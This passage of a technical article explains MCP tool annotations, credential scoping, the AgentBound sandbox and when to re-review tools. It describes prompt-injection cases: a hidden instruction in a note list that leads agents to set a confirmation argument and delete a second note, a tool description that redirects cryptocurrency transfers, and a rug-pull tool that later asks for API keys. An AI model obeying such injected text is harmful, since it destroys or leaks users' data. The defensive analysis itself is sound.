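Under these definitions, the provider of `send_email` could honestly set `destructiveHint` to false because sending an email only adds a message, even though nobody can take it back. None of the hints covers whether a tool reads private data. A March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog lists five proposals, including a draft from GitHub and OpenAI for annotations about trust and sensitivity.

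The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Each client has to decide which servers to trust, and according to the Model Context Protocol post, most trust any server the user has installed. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it can't trust, and the compromise was to call every annotation a hint.

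### How a false hint changes the verdict

The same post suggests a rule that blocks open-world tools in any session that has accessed private data. Dana's agent reads the payroll file before all three of her requests, so the verdict depends entirely on how the provider has annotated `send_email`:

| `openWorldHint` on `send_email` | A (to Omar) | B (to Omar, after the PDF) | C (to an outside address, after the PDF) |
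| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| true, which is correct | deny | deny | deny |
| false | allow | allow | allow |

With the false hint, the engine applies the rule correctly but still lets the payroll data out. The correct hint stops the leak but also blocks request A, because the hint describes the tool and not the recipient.

A false hint may be an honest mistake. "External" can mean outside the company's network or outside the local machine, so someone who wrote an email tool for internal messages might reasonably set `openWorldHint` to false. If another company connected the tool to an ordinary mail server, the hint would be wrong.

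### A database tool that accepts any query

The specification includes an example tool called `execute_sql`, which takes a region and a query and runs the query on a database. SQL is a language for both reading and changing databases, so four different facts matter here:

- **The declaration:** the provider describes the tool as running SQL and might also mark it read-only.
- **The code:** the tool may pass on any query it receives, including one that deletes a table.
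- **The credential:** the database account that the tool uses may have access to one table or to everything.
- **The arguments:** the model writes a particular query, which may read an invoice or delete all of them.

Suppose the code passes on every query. The same three calls then have very different results with two different accounts:

| Query | Account that can only read invoices | Administrator's account |
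| --- | --- | --- |
| `SELECT total FROM invoices` | returns the totals | returns the totals |
| `SELECT salary FROM payroll` | the database refuses | returns the salaries |
| `DROP TABLE invoices` | the database refuses | deletes the invoices |

In symbols:

```
effects of a call = effects(code, arguments) ∩ permitted(credential)
```

The formula doesn't include the declaration. Giving the tool a read-only account would stop the third query, but marking the tool read-only would not. The narrow account is also more reliable than a rule that inspects the query. For example, a rule that accepts only queries beginning with `SELECT` would still let the agent read the salaries. Another option is to replace the tool with a narrower one, such as `get_invoice_total`, whose only argument is an invoice number.

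Some providers try to make a dangerous tool safer by having it refuse to run without an argument such as `confirm=true`, but the model writes the arguments and can set this one itself. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Neither Side Confirms* by asking an agent to delete one note. The list that the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete a second note. Even when the hidden text didn't mention the confirmation argument, the models set it and deleted the second note in 127 of 169 attempts. All five models were low-cost, and one never tried to delete the second note.

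### AgentBound: limits that don't depend on the hints

Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer with all of the user's privileges. A server that only looks up the weather may therefore be able to read every file that Dana can. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBound*, give each server a manifest, a list of the capabilities it needs, modelled on the permissions that Android apps declare. AgentBound then enforces the list:

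1. The manifest names general capabilities from a fixed vocabulary, such as reading files, running commands or using the network.
2. The user turns these into specific permissions, such as one folder or one web address. AgentBound aborts if the agent asks for a permission that the manifest doesn't cover.
3. AgentBound starts the server in a container, an isolated environment that gives it only the approved folders and settings.
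4. A firewall blocks all network traffic except to the approved addresses.

Much of the protection depends on how narrowly each permission is defined. In the manifests that Bühler and colleagues generated for 296 popular servers, 83.1% needed outgoing network access and 74.1% needed to read files, so at least 57% needed both. If neither permission has narrower limits, a server with both could read a file and send it to an attacker.

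A language model generates each manifest by reading the server's code and documentation and drafting a list of capabilities, with a reason for each. It does this five times, and a second model merges the drafts. The software rejects any capability outside the vocabulary. The API calls for all 296 servers cost about $99, including a second set of manifests generated with Android's own permissions for comparison.

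The paper reports that 80.9% of the manifests were correct, but this figure is based on few replies. The researchers sent manifests to the maintainers of 96 servers, and 74% never replied. The paper's percentages imply that 17 maintainers accepted their manifest, 4 rejected it and 4 were still discussing it, so 80.9% is 17 of the 21 who had decided. Even if the maintainers who replied were typical, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 92%.

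Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 decisions (about 96%) about whether a server needed a capability, but only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. Most of the errors were on the safe side. The generated manifests left out 23 needed capabilities, which could stop a server from working, and included 6 unnecessary ones, which would give a server too much access.

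Bühler and colleagues then ran malicious servers inside AgentBound:

| Attack | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A server tries to steal a private login key | blocked | the user hasn't approved access to the key file |
| Maps and weather servers switch to an attacker's address | blocked | the firewall allows only the approved address |
| A clock tool's description contains an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers | not blocked | a different tool makes the transfer, through a service it may use |
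| SQL injection against a messaging server | not blocked | the server needs access to its database |

In a public set of ten deliberately vulnerable servers, AgentBound stopped the attacks on six and missed those on three. The tenth combined several attacks, and AgentBound stopped only some of them. The sandbox added a few hundred milliseconds to server startup, but less than a millisecond to each later operation.

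These tests used manifests that described what the servers *should* do. The researchers generated the manifests for the maps and weather servers, for example, from the original, harmless versions. If a company generated a manifest from code that was already malicious, the model might list the attacker's address as a legitimate need. Someone therefore has to compare the manifest with the tool's purpose as well as its code.

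AgentBound wouldn't stop request C. The `send_email` server has to connect to the mail server, and the outside address is an argument sent over that permitted connection, much like the redirected transfer. AgentBound and FLOWSH both limit what a running program can do, but only FLOWSH labels the data.

### What published servers declare

Providers often leave out the annotations. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly sampled 400 servers from the official registry that run locally and come from npm, a library of JavaScript packages. Only 195 started, of which 72 annotated every tool, 122 annotated none and one offered no tools. Of the 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no annotations, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked set of well-known servers. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) studied a different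 sample and found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools (17.5%) and security guidance in only 7% of the descriptions.

Clients often ignore the annotations that do exist. Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source applications and developer toolkits that connect to MCP servers. By default, 32 had no approval step, and marking a tool as destructive changed nothing in 39 of the 41.

Yao and colleagues also estimated what would happen if applications followed the cautious defaults. They paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications in their set. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool could run without a person's approval. This would fall to 5.4% if every application required approval for any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive. In the remaining pairs, the tool's provider has marked it as one or the other. Some of these annotations are presumably false, but others may be honest,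 because the researchers counted sending a message as destructive and MCP's definition arguably doesn't.

The extra protection would mean many more prompts, and so more approval fatigue. For tools that looked destructive but turned out not to be, the application would ask the user in 82.6% of pairs, up from 32.5%.

The evidence on excessive permissions is less precise. Bühler and colleagues cite a study of 2,562 servers by Zhihao Li and colleagues, which found that servers frequently had more privileges than were justified. Automatic scanners can look for dangerous servers, but their alerts need checking. Afsar cites work by Chen and colleagues in which people confirmed fewer than half of the scanner alerts in a sample.

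### An entry for the email tool

A tool inventory should keep the provider's claims separate from what the company has verified. For `send_email`, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Provider | the mail supplier, with the server's address |
| Version | 2.4.1, with a hash of the package and another of the tool's definition |
| Declared behaviour | not read-only, not destructive, open-world |
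| Verified capabilities | sends to any address; cannot read the mailbox (tested 2 March) |
| Credential scope | may send mail as Dana |
| Data reached | anything the agent puts in the message |
| Arguments to check | `to` and `body` |
| Reviewer | head of finance systems |

A hash is a short code computed from a file or text, and it changes if anyone alters the content.

The company has to collect much of this itself. A tool definition in Model Context Protocol's software has fields for the tool's name, description, arguments and annotations, among others, but no dedicated field for its provider, version or credential scope. The server's name isn't a reliable identifier because the specification doesn't guarantee that it is unique. A model could draft the entry for a person to correct, as Ji and colleagues did with SEAgent's labels, but the tool's description won't show what the credential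 permits. AgentCore's generated schema has the same limit because it comes from the tools' descriptions.

The reviewer should also use the agent's own token to request the list of tools. A server may offer different tools depending on the caller's permissions, so an administrator's list could include tools that Dana's agent can't use, or omit some that it can.

### When to review a tool again

In a "rug pull", a server behaves well until people trust it and then changes. *AgentBound* gives the example of a weather tool whose description changes after the third call to include an instruction to read a configuration file and retrieve API keys. Someone reviewing the tool at installation would find nothing wrong.

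Any of these changes should prompt a new review:

- The hash of the package or the tool's definition changes.
- The server moves to a new address or a new owner.
- The credential gains a permission.
- Someone connects the tool to another source of data.

The company can't rely on the server to announce changes. Under the specification, a server that supports change notices *should* send one when its tool list changes, but only to clients that have subscribed. It is safer for the client to compare the hash every time it fetches the list, and to hold back any tool whose definition has changed until someone reviews it.

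Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, compared 120 snapshots of the official registry over 89 days and found that 11.9% of servers' records changed within 30 days. At that rate, if Dana's company used 40 servers, it would have about five to look at each month. The actual number could be quite different, because the registry records don't include the tools' own definitions or code.

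Checking only the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught about 20% of the known servers whose registry descriptions changed next. Bharti recommends rechecking whenever a description's hash changes and checking everything periodically.

The periodic check matters most for tools that run on the provider's computers. The provider can replace the code there without changing the tool's definition, so every hash the company can compute stays the same. Repeating the original tests might reveal the change, but only after the agent has used the new code. Until then, the main protection is a credential that permits no more than the tool needs.
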